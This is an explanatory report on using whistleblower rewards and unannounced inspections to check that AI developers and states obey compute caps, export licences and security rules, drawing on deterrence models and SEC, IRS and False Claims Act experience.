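# Whistleblower rewards and unannounced inspections for verifying AI developers' compliance

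## What AI developers could hide, and what would deter them

Whistleblower rewards and unannounced inspections are two ways to check whether developers of artificial intelligence (AI) obey rules on how they build it. A whistleblower reward, or bounty, is money that an authority pays to someone whose information exposes a violation. An unannounced inspection is a site visit made without warning. Financial regulators already pay such rewards, and inspectors under nuclear and chemical weapons treaties already visit sites at short notice. Both tools need little new technology, which is a large part of their appeal for AI. The verifier is whoever does the checking, whether a regulator, a treaty body or a rival state.

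Most of the rules in question apply to compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models. A developer trains a large model by running thousands of specialised chips in a data centre for months. This produces the model's weights, a file of numbers that anyone with a copy and enough chips can run. Engineers measure compute in chips, chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) or floating-point operations (FLOP), which are individual arithmetic steps. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) explain that chips are a better target for rules than the other ingredients of AI because they have relatively few other uses, unlike electricity, and take up a lot of room, unlike datasets and algorithms.

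### The rules and the ways around them

Some rules would cap large training runs or require developers to report them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and their verification. Four of them would prohibit training above a threshold of between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP, depending on the proposal, and three of those four would also license or monitor smaller runs. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the training compute of that year's most powerful systems at roughly 10^25 FLOP, so the lowest threshold is well below what developers had already used.

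*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty for an agreed pause by Aaron Scher and colleagues, goes further. It would put chip use at declared sites under continuous on-site verification and oblige parties to power down hardware whose use the verifier cannot check well enough. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Representative Yassamin Ansari wants Congress to pause advanced development, while President Trump opposes anything that would "control or stifle" the technology.

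Chip export licences, by contrast, are already in force. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff) describes a US Commerce Department rule, effective from 19 November 2026, under which an overseas data-centre operator can need a licence for using chips already on its premises if it starts to supply significant computing power to a company headquartered in China. An operator could therefore break the rule without moving any chips. To address chips that are moved, a pending bill, the Chip Security Act, would require a way to verify where exported chips are, through facility inspections, company attestations or location signals (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Congressional leaders have agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence act, but that act still had to pass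 when Eastland reported the agreement in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

Finally, a rule may require developers to protect their chips and model weights from theft and to report when that protection fails. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no U.S. federal law specifically requires AI companies to notify the government of safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, though some states have passed incident-reporting laws.

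A developer could evade such rules by running a data centre that it doesn't declare to the verifier. Larger sites are harder to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellite images reliably reveal facilities that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, because their cooling equipment looks too large for the building. A site with 1,000 such chips can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 chips fits inside a 12-metre shipping container. These figures assume that the developer isn't trying to disguise the site, and the 10,000-chip figure rests on a single open analysis. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a verifier cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a developer is determined to conceal them.

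Sales records somewhat limit how large a hidden cluster could be. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It has identified the facilities that house only about 15% of the chips, though that separate effort covered only large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would leave on the order of a million chips without a known owner, and they treat that number as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

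In undeclared use of a declared data centre, the operator admits to owning the chips but misreports what they do, for instance by describing a prohibited training run as a month of answering customers' queries. This requires no secret building, and the data centre looks normal from outside.

Diversion means moving chips away from their recorded location. A smuggler may ship them across a border, or an owner may move a few racks to another of its sites. Diverted chips can supply an undeclared data centre, so the two often occur together, but diversion can break an export licence even if the chips are then used for something harmless, such as running a shop's chatbot.

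A developer whose chips or model weights are stolen may be a victim, but it may still want to hide that it neglected its security duties, or that it knows of the theft and has kept quiet. Stolen chips would be missing from a count of the developer's hardware, but copying model weights removes nothing, so the chip counts stay correct.

### Checking declarations and looking for what they omit

Baker and colleagues start from a distinction that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, applies to the declarations it receives: are they correct, and are they complete? For AI, organisations would declare which large clusters of chips they own and what they use them for. The verifier then has four things to establish:

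- that the declared work really took place as described;
- that this work, if truthfully described, satisfies the rules;
- that declared clusters did no large undeclared work;
- that no large undeclared clusters exist, either inside known data centres or elsewhere.

If all four hold, no large violation can have occurred, where "large" means thousands of high-end chips running for several months. The scheme does not cover smaller projects. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that AI research needs relatively few chips, so this is a real gap for any rule on research as opposed to full-scale training. The scheme is also poorly suited to dealing with theft. Baker and colleagues designed it for rules on models, data and code, and make no general claim that it covers a company's cybersecurity. They add that whistleblower programmes would suit one part of that job, finding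 out whether staff actually follow the security practices the company professes.

To reach the four goals they propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle do the whole job if fully built:

1. security features inside the AI chips;
2. network taps, devices that intercept the data passing between chips;
3. analog sensors that measure, for example, power use;
4. whistleblower programmes;
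5. interviews of personnel;
6. the work of national intelligence agencies.

The first three need technology that engineers have yet to build or test under attack. The last three rely on people and could start sooner. They take advantage of the large number of people who work on AI models. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 credits 287 contributors, and Google DeepMind's paper on Gemini credits 1,254. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that it is uncertain how well these three would work, because a violator can confine the secret to a small group of loyal and closely watched staff, and automation may reduce the number of people who need to know. Their study is a RAND working paper that had not gone through formal peer review.

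Baker and colleagues class inspections for undeclared clusters as a supplement to the six layers, because inspectors first need some idea of where to look and would struggle to find a site that is under water or otherwise well hidden. Inspectors have more to do at declared sites, where someone has to check that the sensors and cameras are intact.

In an earlier list, from 2024, Wasil and colleagues instead sorted ten methods for detecting unauthorised training and unauthorised data centres by whose consent they need. A state can use five of them on its own: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers need access that the suspected state must grant. Chip location tracking and automatic reports of unauthorised chip use depend on agreements about hardware. On this view, a rival state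 can offer rewards to insiders without permission but has to negotiate inspections. Later work by Baker and colleagues qualifies the point about insiders, because the features that make a whistleblower programme effective, such as regular private meetings with employees, also need the other side's cooperation.

### Counting chip-hours

Compute accounting is the attempt to show that declared work uses up the available compute. Suppose that a developer declares a data centre with 100,000 chips. Over a 30-day month of 720 hours those chips could supply

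100,000 × 720 = 72 million chip-hours.

If the declared work explains 85% of that, or 61.2 million chip-hours, then 10.8 million are unaccounted for, equivalent to 15,000 chips running nonstop for the month. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at peak in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, and Baker and colleagues say that training runs commonly achieve about half of a chip's peak. At that rate, the unexplained hours amount to about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. This exceeds the strict ceiling in two of the four proposals that set one, so the gap could conceal a serious violation.

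It may also conceal nothing. Chips stand idle, break down and repeat failed jobs, and the figure of 85% is itself an estimate. In one method that Baker and colleagues describe, the verifier takes the number of operations in the declared work and divides it by the number that a chip should manage in an hour:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × assumed utilisation).

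Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the work achieves, and in practice it can range from below 1% to around 90%. If the verifier assumes 50% but an honest developer with less efficient software gets 42.5%, the formula accounts for exactly 85% of the hours. The remaining 10.8 million hours are unexplained, even though every chip did only declared work.

The verifier's estimate of utilisation can also be too low. If the verifier assumes 50% and the developer has reached 60% without disclosing it, the developer can finish the declared work in five-sixths of the time. The declared work still appears to account for all 72 million chip-hours, but 12 million are free for something else. Baker and colleagues therefore want the verifier to assume a high utilisation and to soften the effect on honest firms by helping them reach it. They also suggest estimating the operations from power measurements,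 or comparing the pattern of power use with what the declared work should produce. Both methods need further research. Every version depends on a correct count of the chips, because the 72 million figure is calculated from that count.

Nuclear inspectors use the term "material unaccounted for" for the difference between the amount of nuclear material recorded in a plant's books and the amount found in a physical count. This difference is seldom exactly zero at a plant that handles material in bulk, because of measurement error and residues in pipes and vessels, so inspectors ask whether it is larger than such causes can explain. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA commonly responds to some ambiguous findings by re-establishing the physical inventory, which is slow and expensive but possible. A compute verifier has a harder task because it can recount the chips but not the chip-hours used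 last month. The only remaining evidence of those is logs, measurements and the memories of the people who were there.

A gap is therefore a reason to ask questions. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier start by requesting clarification and investigating the suspicious site or staff more closely. If doubt persists, the verifier could demand more intrusive checks or, in extreme cases, a temporary shutdown of the chips. Baker and colleagues also consider partial penalties for unresolved ambiguity. Without such penalties, a developer could split a large violation into small ones, each too unclear to punish.

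### When concealment does not pay

A developer that weighs only money will compare what it gains by concealment with what it expects to lose. Write G for the gain, p for the detection probability (the chance that the verifier discovers the violation within a stated period) and F for the penalty. Concealment does not pay when

p × F > G.

If a developer would gain $10 billion from a violation and has a 20% chance of being caught, the penalty must exceed $50 billion to deter it. At a 50% chance, anything above $20 billion is enough. At 5%, the penalty must exceed $200 billion, which few companies could pay. A company worth $30 billion couldn't pay even $50 billion, so deterring it by fines alone would require a detection probability above one-third. Deterrence also depends on the developer's own estimate of the chance of detection, so a whistleblower reward it hasn't heard of won't deter it.

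The p in the formula should be the chance of detection on the route where detection is least likely, because, as Baker and colleagues observe, a rational violator will choose the least risky route. If a verifier would catch 60% of undeclared uses in known data centres but only 20% of undeclared data centres, the developer would build an undeclared data centre, and p would be 20%. Adding sensors to the known data centres would not raise p.

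False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a developer that may be punished even if it complies has less to lose by cheating. A verifier that treats every missing chip-hour as proof of cheating risks such errors. If q is the chance that the verifier wrongly punishes a compliant developer, the condition becomes (p − q) × F > G. In the example, a 5% rate of wrongful penalties raises the required penalty from $50 billion to about $67 billion.

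The simple condition assumes that a developer has already collected the whole gain by the time it is caught. If the $10 billion built up evenly over a year and the verifier stopped the project after three months, a detected developer would keep only $2.5 billion, and the required penalty would fall to $42.5 billion. Wasil and colleagues therefore ask for reliable warning before the violator has gained any meaningful advantage. The condition also treats penalties as fines, but a regulator may be able to revoke a developer's licence to train models or buy chips. The developer would then lose its future income, and that loss could easily outweigh a fine.

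A company may believe that the first developer to reach a certain capability will dominate its market for good, and a government may expect a decisive military advantage. For them, the gain G is so large that no realistic F makes the inequality hold, so the verifier has to find the project in time to stop it.

### A state checking a company, and states checking each other

A government that checks a company within its own borders can use courts, customs records and police. The company can threaten its staff or mislead inspectors, but it cannot lawfully refuse a search warrant, and it usually depends on suppliers and cloud providers that do not want to be implicated in its violations.

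Those advantages can disappear when states verify each other's compliance, because the suspected developer's government may be helping it hide violations. Baker and colleagues plan for the case in which chip designers, manufacturers, cloud providers and users all collude under government direction, so the verifier can trust none of them. Such a government can refuse entry to inspectors or intercept an employee's message before it reaches a foreign verifier. It can also claim afterwards that a company acted alone. Baker and colleagues would counter that claim with a duty to report, under which a government comes under suspicion itself if it fails to report a violation it should have noticed on its territory.

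The United States and China have so far agreed to much less. The AI dialogue and incident channel they announced in September 2026 have no verification or enforcement mechanism, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, by Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), explores what the two countries could check through oversight, technical proofs or infrastructure. Shih, Song and colleagues say that these mechanisms vary in maturity and still need research and testing.

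The penalty also changes when the violator is a state, because no regulator can fine a great power $50 billion or withdraw its licence. Baker and colleagues list ways the other parties could respond instead, including sanctions, export controls, ceasing to comply themselves and, at the extreme, cyber or military attack. All of these hurt the side that imposes them, so a government considering cheating has some reason to doubt that the others would act.

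## How a reward changes the choices of employees and companies

A reward gives an engineer who learns that her employer is hiding a training run more reason to report it. It also affects the employer's decisions about whom to tell and whether the violation is still worth the risk.

### What an insider stands to gain and lose

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, recommend that an AI programme pay informants a percentage of the penalty. Their model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets and pays 10–30% of the sanction that results from a tip. At the moment she decides, an insider doesn't know whether she will ever receive this money, so its value to her is

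expected award = share × penalty × chance of payment.

The chance of payment is the chance that the authority takes up the tip, proves the violation, collects the fine and accepts that her information led to it. For someone who weighs everything in money, reporting is worthwhile if

expected award + moral satisfaction > lost pay + lost equity + harm from retaliation.

Suppose the engineer holds $5 million in company shares, which she will forfeit if the company dismisses her. The programme pays 20% of the fine, she expects a fine of $50 million, and she puts her chance of payment at 10%. Her expected award is 0.2 × $50 million × 0.1 = $1 million. If she is certain she will be dismissed, the award is too small unless doing the right thing is worth the other $4 million to her. Even if she puts the chance of dismissal at only 50%, her expected loss is $2.5 million, which is still more than the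 expected award.

Giving her a larger percentage of the fine would barely help, because even if she received all of it, her expected award would only match the value of her shares. Raising the chance of payment to 50% would have the same effect with her percentage left at 20%, and so would raising the fine to $250 million. An authority that wants more tips may therefore gain more from handling them competently than from advertising a higher percentage.

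Whistleblowers often suffer the losses in the formula. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. Between 57% and 67% of them suffered retaliation, and between 43% and 57% suffered harm to their careers (the ranges reflect missing information). Four received death threats. The sample includes only famous cases in which the tip succeeded, so it leaves out people who kept quiet because they had too much to lose. Staff at leading AI developers may have even more to lose. Beri and Baker cite a claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that Meta offered several of his employees signing bonuses of $100 million. They also describe the industry as tight-knit, which increases the social losses from reporting.

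Moral satisfaction is harder to value in money, but it seems to matter a great deal. At least 26 of the 30 whistleblowers acted partly for moral reasons, while money played a part for eight. This comparison understates how much money can motivate people, since only four of the 30 used a legal process that could have paid them. Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality* reports that in a survey of more than 42,000 US government employees, moral concerns also weighed more heavily than fear of reprisal or satisfaction with rewards at work. For many insiders, then, a reward only needs to cover the part of their losses from reporting that moral satisfaction doesn't make up for.

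### How many people a violator can afford to tell

A company cannot know which of its employees will talk, but it can control how many of them have something to tell. Let n be the number of people who know about the violation, and let q now stand for the chance that any one of them reports it. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them stay silent is (1 − q)^n, so the chance of at least one report is

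1 − (1 − q)^n.

If each informed person has a 1% chance of reporting (q = 1%), the chance of at least one report is 87% with 200 informed people and 18% with 20. If all 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 paper had known of a violation, the chance would have been 94%.

A reward raises q, the chance that each person who knows will report. If it doubles q to 2%, the chance of a report from 20 people rises to 33%, which gives the company a reason to tell fewer people. A company that will accept a 20% chance of a report can tell 22 people when q is 1% but only 11 when q is 2%, so the reward can halve the team even if nobody claims it.

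A smaller team slows the hidden project. The company must either get by with 11 engineers or use others who don't know what their work is for and so cannot easily spot mistakes or suggest improvements. The delay also gives each person more time to report. If each person has a 1% chance of reporting within a year, the chance of a report from 20 people working for one year is 18%. It is also 18% for ten people who need two years for the same work, because both teams work 20 person-years. Cutting the team therefore makes the secret safer only if it reduces the total person-years, for example because AI systems do more of the work.

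Companies can also choose carefully whom they confide in. *Whistle‐blowing and the incentive to hire* (2024) models how rewards distort hiring by employers that break the law, and weighs the lost productivity against the rewards' benefits. A verifier would welcome that loss in a prohibited project, but not in the company's lawful work.

Alternatively, the company can pay insiders not to report. It need not pay the engineer anything extra, since her shares already outweigh the award. But if reporting would leave each insider $1 million better off, matching that gain would cost $20 million for 20 people and $200 million for 200, which is four times the $50 million fine. Wallmeier (2023), in *The Hidden Costs of Whistleblower Protection*, cites a theoretical model by Friebel and Guriev in which such bribes can also lower the company's productivity by weakening the incentive to work hard.

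The formula assumes that people decide independently whether to report. Colleagues on a secret project rarely do, because they hear the same threats from management and share the same opinion of the authority. When everyone has the same reason to keep quiet, a large staff gives much less protection against concealment. Suppose there is an even chance that the whole staff trusts the reward programme, making q 2%, or that nobody does, making q zero. The average q is still 1%, but the chance of at least one report from 200 people drops from 87% to 49%.

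The value of q may also change as the team shrinks. In a group of 20, management has only 20 suspects, so each member may be more afraid to report. Someone in a group of 200 may assume that a colleague will report. The figures of 87% and 18% show how strongly team size matters, but they are not forecasts for any actual company.

### How large the reward should be

*Of Snitches and Riches* (Givati, 2017) uses an economic model to look for the lowest reward that still deters a violation. The model includes what the informant personally loses by reporting, the chance that a true report fails, and the risk that rewards attract false reports.

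The required reward rises with the ratio of the violator's gain to the penalty, because deterrence requires the chance of detection to exceed that ratio. If a violation earns $10 million and carries a $20 million fine, the chance of detection must be above 50%. The threshold falls to 10% for a violation that earns $100 million and carries a $1 billion fine. Givati therefore concludes that the less serious violation may call for the larger reward, because the law often punishes it lightly and a higher chance of a report has to make up for the light penalty.

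The reward must also be larger when the informant has more to lose. Givati gives the example of young start-up employees, who may need a larger reward than car workers near retirement because they have more future earnings at risk. AI engineers resemble the start-up employees. The reward must be higher still if true reports often fail, because informants are then less likely to be paid. Givati points out that the SEC's and the US tax authority's regulations for setting awards list none of these factors.

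His earlier and more formal paper, *A theory of whistleblower rewards* (2016), complicates this advice. It finds that as the informant has more to lose, the optimal reward rises over some ranges and falls over others. One plausible explanation is that persuading an insider with a great deal to lose can take a reward so large that it attracts too many false reports, so the authority does better to spend its money elsewhere. The paper also finds that rewards are a better tool than additional police and investigators when the risk of a false report is small.

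Beri and Baker explain that the reward must also be smaller than the sanction, or the company and the informant could collude. If the fine were $50 million and the reward $60 million, they could break the law together, have one report the other, pay the fine, collect the reward and split the remaining $10 million. With a $50 million fine, this limit rules out any reward large enough to make reporting worthwhile on financial grounds alone for the engineer with $5 million in shares and a 10% chance of payment.

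Successful false reports weaken deterrence as a verifier's false alarms do, by narrowing the difference between a violator's chance of punishment and a compliant company's. Suppose that rewards raise a violator's chance of punishment from 20% to 40%. If a compliant company's chance rises from zero to 5%, the difference grows from 20 to 35 percentage points and deterrence improves. If the compliant company's chance rises to 25% instead, the difference shrinks to 15 points and the reward weakens deterrence. Givati's 2017 article nevertheless recommends a higher reward when false reports are more likely to succeed, arguing that a higher reward increases true reports disproportionately. His 2016 paper again finds a nonmonotonic relationship.

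False tips are probably more harmful than Beri and Baker suggest. They infer that an office can tolerate many of them as long as it rarely acts on them. But Wallmeier describes a laboratory experiment by Mechtenberg and colleagues in which legal protection for whistleblowers encouraged false reports. This made every report less informative, so more reports did not necessarily lead to more investigations. Many false tips can therefore protect violators even if no innocent company pays a fine.

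*Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* (Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo, 2017) examines how to deter false reports. In its model, whistleblowers who face severe retaliation need larger rewards, and larger rewards require tougher sanctions against people who lie to obtain them. Courts must also be accurate enough to distinguish true reports from false ones. The paper concludes that reward programmes are not viable where institutions are weak, but notes that fraudulent reports have not been a major problem in several US programmes.

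The right policy also depends on why people report. In *An economic model of whistle-blower policy*, Heyes and Kapur (2009) model rival psychological theories of whistleblowing and work out the best policy under each. They find that maximal penalties are not generally optimal, nor is routinely pursuing every complaint, even if pursuit costs nothing. Motives could matter because, for example, a harsher penalty may encourage an employee with a grudge to report but deter one who wants the violation to stop without her colleagues suffering. At least a third of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample appeared to hold a grudge.

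### Whether money crowds out conscience

If most insiders act partly for moral reasons, paying them could weaken that motive, so that reporting rises less than expected or even falls. Economists call this crowding out. Beri and Baker cite Wallmeier's paper as a review that finds conflicting experimental evidence on this question. The paper in fact mainly reports his own experiment on whistleblower protection, but its short survey of earlier work does contrast two results.

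In a laboratory experiment reported in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020) put volunteers into imaginary firms of three, with six others playing members of the public. A manager could break the law in a way that benefited the firm's employees and cost the public money. Employees could report the manager, who was then automatically penalized, but they bore a cost for reporting. Some versions of the game offered a reward that more than covered this cost, and some let members of the public send whistleblowers a smiling or frowning face. Encouragingly, rewards made reporting significantly more likely and did not substantially crowd out the motives that came from expecting praise or blame.

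The discouraging result comes from schools in Afghanistan. Fiorin (2022), in *Reporting Peers’ Wrongdoing*, ran a telephone survey in which 2,040 education employees could say which of their colleagues had been absent. He offered some of them money for each absent colleague they named. He also told some that the government might see their reports and punish the absentees, and promised others that it would not. The share of employees who reported a recent absence was as follows:

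| | No reward | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment possible | 15.2% | 10.4% |
| No punishment | 6.4% | 12.1% |

Rewards nearly doubled reporting when a report could not harm colleagues, but cut it by about a third when it could. In a later survey, 42% of employees thought it wrong to report a colleague without pay, and 69% had reservations about doing so for a reward. Rewards reduced reporting only in schools where a majority opposed paid reporting. They did not make reports less accurate, which is evidence against the fear that rewards mainly encourage lying.

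The Afghan rewards were worth a few hours' work, and Fiorin accepts that larger ones might have increased reporting overall. The SEC, by contrast, has paid awards of tens of millions of dollars. Iwasaki (2025), in *Environmental Governance and Whistleblower Rewards*, asked American adults to imagine working for a carmaker whose vehicles illegally emitted harmful gases. Of those who said they would not report this to the authorities unpaid, 73% said they would for $200,000. Answers to a hypothetical question are weak evidence of what people would actually do, but they suggest that the size of the payment matters.

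Who suffers from a report may matter as much. A fine on a large AI developer falls mostly on its shareholders, so reporting the company is less like informing on the teacher in the next classroom. A hidden project run by 11 people who have worked side by side for a year is much closer to the Afghan schools, especially if those people could go to prison. Rewards encourage secrecy, which may therefore produce close-knit teams like this one, where rewards work worst. *Hijacking the Moral Imperative* supports the general warning that rewards can discourage reporting. In its experiment, incentive programmes inhibited reporting more than offering nothing did in certain contexts.

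A reward may also lead employees to skip their company's internal channels and go straight to the authority that pays. *How External Whistleblower Rewards Affect Internal Reporting* predicts that most employees will stop reporting internally once the outside reward exceeds a certain size. In Iwasaki's survey, 61% of the people he classed as prosocial and 45.5% of those he classed as individualistic said they would always report internally, even if that meant losing the reward. How much this matters for AI depends on who is responsible for the violation. An internal report may quickly stop a few staff who are diverting chips without management's knowledge, but if management ordered a hidden training run, the report only warns the people responsible.

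### A share, a fixed sum or compensation

A percentage award is a share of the fine, so it never exceeds the fine. But it pays less when the fine is smaller, which, by Givati's first result, is when the authority needs each insider to be more willing to report. At 20%, the informant in the earlier example would receive $200 million from the $1 billion fine but only $4 million from the $20 million fine. A percentage award also gives the informant a reason to delay reporting if a longer violation would bring a larger fine, and it pays nothing if the company goes bankrupt before the authority collects.

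A fixed bounty avoids these problems. The authority can announce the amount in advance and can pay even if it stops a project before any fine is due. However, someone has to fund the bounty, and the authority must still set it below the smallest sanction that could apply, or collusion becomes profitable again.

Rodrigues (2022), in *Optimizing Whistleblowing*, distinguishes rewards from policies that aim to restore what the whistleblower lost through retaliation. For the engineer, a reliable promise to replace $5 million in shares would be worth more than a 10% chance of $10 million. She would then need no reward beyond moral satisfaction, and an outsider with nothing to lose would gain nothing by inventing a story. Rodrigues also distinguishes programmes run through an agency from those that let the whistleblower sue in court. An insider who doubts that the agency will act would have a better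 chance of payment if she could sue.

### Accomplices and multiple informants

The people with the best evidence have often taken part in the violation. Between 20% and 33% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample were complicit. Excluding them from rewards would deprive the verifier of some of its best witnesses, but paying them means rewarding lawbreakers and could tempt someone to start a violation in order to report it.

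Experiments on cartels, in which companies secretly agree on prices, give some support for paying accomplices to report. Butler and colleagues describe one by Bigoni and colleagues in which a reward for the first company to confess led to high reporting rates and strongly deterred new cartels. In an earlier experiment by Apesteguia and colleagues, reporting rose but prices did not fall. Abbink and Wu studied bribery and found that amnesty and rewards strongly deterred one-off deals but had a limited effect on partners who dealt with each other repeatedly. A hidden AI project is more like the repeated case because it depends on people who work together every day.

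Paying only the first informant pushes an insider to hurry if she thinks a colleague is about to report, which helps a verifier that needs to stop the project early. If she thinks nobody else will report, she can wait without risking the reward. Later witnesses get nothing, even though the first tip may be too vague to prove anything without their evidence.

Paying everyone invites a different abuse, in which one person reports under several names. *Argus* (2021), which designs bounties for informers on digital piracy, sets out formal conditions for preventing it. Adding reports must never increase the total that any group of informers receives, and an earlier informer must receive at least as much as a later one. A simple rule from previous work pays each of n informers

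c × 2^(1 − n),

where c is the full bounty. A single informer receives all of c. Two receive half each, so someone who poses as two people gains nothing, and someone who poses as three receives only three-quarters of c in total. The rule is hard on honest informers, though. If ten people report, each receives about 0.2% of the bounty, so an insider who expects many others to come forward has almost no financial reason to join them. Paying the earliest informer most and keeping a guaranteed amount for the others would soften this effect.

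### When the violator is a state

A whistleblower whose award is a percentage of the fine gets nothing if there is no fine. This may happen if a government runs the hidden project or shields the company that does. The reward would then have to be a fixed sum from another source. Beri and Baker suggest an international whistleblower programme for AI agreements but leave open who would pay.

The parties to an agreement could pay into a common reward fund in advance. The US Congress set up a comparable domestic fund, the Investor Protection Fund, to finance the SEC's awards. A common fund would be of little use if every party had to approve each payment, since the accused state would refuse. A rival government could instead pay rewards itself. Fiorin mentions that in 2020 the US government sent text messages to phones in Russia and Iran, offering money for information about hackers who meddled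 in American elections.

Rewards from a rival carry higher risks for both the insider and the payer. The insider may face prison for treason and can hardly spend the money if she stays in her country, so any serious offer would have to include a way out for her and probably for her family. The payer cannot easily punish someone abroad for lying, which removes one of the safeguards in the model by Buccirossi and colleagues. The accused government could exploit this by sending a false informant to waste the rival's time or to discredit later, true tips. The payer can limit the damage by withholding most of the money until it has independently confirmed the tip, but the insider then has to take her risk first and is less likely to be paid.

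## What paid tips have achieved in finance, tax and fraud enforcement

US agencies have long paid people who expose securities fraud, unpaid tax and fraud against the government. This record offers evidence on how many insiders will respond to a reward and how useful their tips will be, which economic models can't settle.

### From a tip to an award at the SEC

Congress created the SEC's whistleblower programme in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, its main reform of financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. An accountant who finds her employer inventing sales to raise its share price can report this under her own name. She can also report it anonymously through a lawyer, but she must identify herself to the SEC before it pays her.

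The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) sets out what a whistleblower must do to earn an award. She must come forward voluntarily, before the SEC or certain other authorities ask her about the matter. Her information must be original, drawn from her own knowledge or analysis. It must also lead to a successful enforcement action with monetary sanctions above $1 million, so a true tip earns nothing if the SEC's investigators never receive it or don't use it.

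If the accountant meets these conditions, the SEC must pay her 10–30% of the money it collects. Several whistleblowers in one case share a single award within those limits. Since December 2020 the SEC has presumed that a whistleblower should receive the full 30% if that would probably be $5 million or less and nothing counts against her. If the SEC collected $10 million, the accountant could normally expect $3 million. If it collected $50 million, she would receive between $5 million and $15 million, depending mainly on how significant her information was and how much she helped the investigation.

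The SEC lowers a whistleblower's award percentage for unreasonable delay in reporting and for involvement in the violation. In fiscal 2025, which ended on 30 September, it reduced eight awards for delay and four because the whistleblower had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it. These reductions discourage whistleblowers from waiting for a larger fine and limit what accomplices can gain.

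Collection is a harder condition to meet. One whistleblower in fiscal 2025 explained complicated transactions to the SEC's staff, saved the staff a lot of time and identified key witnesses, but received no payment because the SEC had collected nothing by the time of its final order.

The SEC's rule that tips must be voluntary could cause problems in a programme for AI. Baker and colleagues propose that verifiers regularly interview developers' staff. An engineer who first revealed a hidden training run in answer to an interviewer's question might then lose her reward. A verifier that used both interviews and rewards would therefore need a different rule.

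### Informants who sue, and informants on tax

The False Claims Act of 1863 gives informants more power than the SEC does. Someone who knows that a company has defrauded the federal government can file a "qui tam" suit on the government's behalf and collect 15–30% of the recovery (Mondaq, *New Whistleblower Rules Encourage a Nation of Paid Informants*). The informant files the suit under seal, and the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to take over the case. If it declines, the informant can continue alone for a larger share. More than half of these suits concern federal healthcare programmes.

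The right to sue protects an informant from an agency that ignores her, but it may be unconstitutional. In September 2024 a federal court in Florida ruled that an informant could not pursue such a suit alone, because he was exercising executive power without being properly appointed. The government appealed, according to Daily Journal's *New programs and rulings may impact whistleblowers' willingness*. In April 2026 *Major Whistleblower Decisions of 2026* still listed constitutional challenges by defendants among the main threats to these suits.

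The Act covers only fraud against the government, so it would not apply to a developer that secretly trained a prohibited model with private money. It could apply to a federal contractor that lied about how well it protected its systems, and the Justice Department already uses it this way against defence contractors under an initiative on cybersecurity fraud.

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, runs a programme closer to the SEC's. Since Congress revised the programme in 2006, the IRS has had to pay informants 15–30% of what it collects in cases where more than $2 million is in dispute. Informants cannot sue the taxpayer themselves if the IRS does nothing. The IRS also waits to pay until the taxpayer can no longer contest the bill or reclaim the money, which can take years. This delay makes the award worth less to someone who loses their salary on the day they report.

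A Justice Department pilot programme from 2024 gives employees and their company each a reason to report misconduct before the other does. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) explains that an informant can earn a share of forfeited assets only if the government doesn't already know about the misconduct. A company that receives an internal complaint can normally expect to avoid prosecution if it reports itself within 120 days and meets other conditions. Debevoise, a law firm that advises companies, warns that employees may therefore bypass internal channels. Faster reporting may outweigh that drawback for a verifier trying to stop a training run that is already under way.

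California may extend whistleblower rewards to data privacy. Assembly Bill 2021, which Assembly Member Pilar Schiavo introduced in February 2026, would let the state's privacy agency pay whistleblowers 15–33% of the fines or settlements it collects. National Law Review's *The Future of Privacy Enforcement?* (2026) reports that, as introduced, the bill lets whistleblowers file anonymously through a lawyer and requires them to have a lawyer to receive an award. As at the SEC, they could not bring the case themselves. The bill shows how easily legislators can copy these rewards into a new field, although privacy law already had fines that could fund them.

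### Tips and awards since fiscal 2024

The SEC paid whistleblowers about $600 million in fiscal 2023, its record year, and much less in each year since. The figures below come from Beri and Baker, National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* (2026), and the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) and its successor. The averages are calculated from those figures.

| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 |
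|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower tips | about 24,980 | about 27,000 | about 26,000 |
| People paid | 47 | 48 | 65 |
| Total awards | $255 million | $60 million | $158 million |
| Average award | $5.4 million | $1.3 million | $2.4 million |
| SEC enforcement actions | 583 | 456 | 348 |

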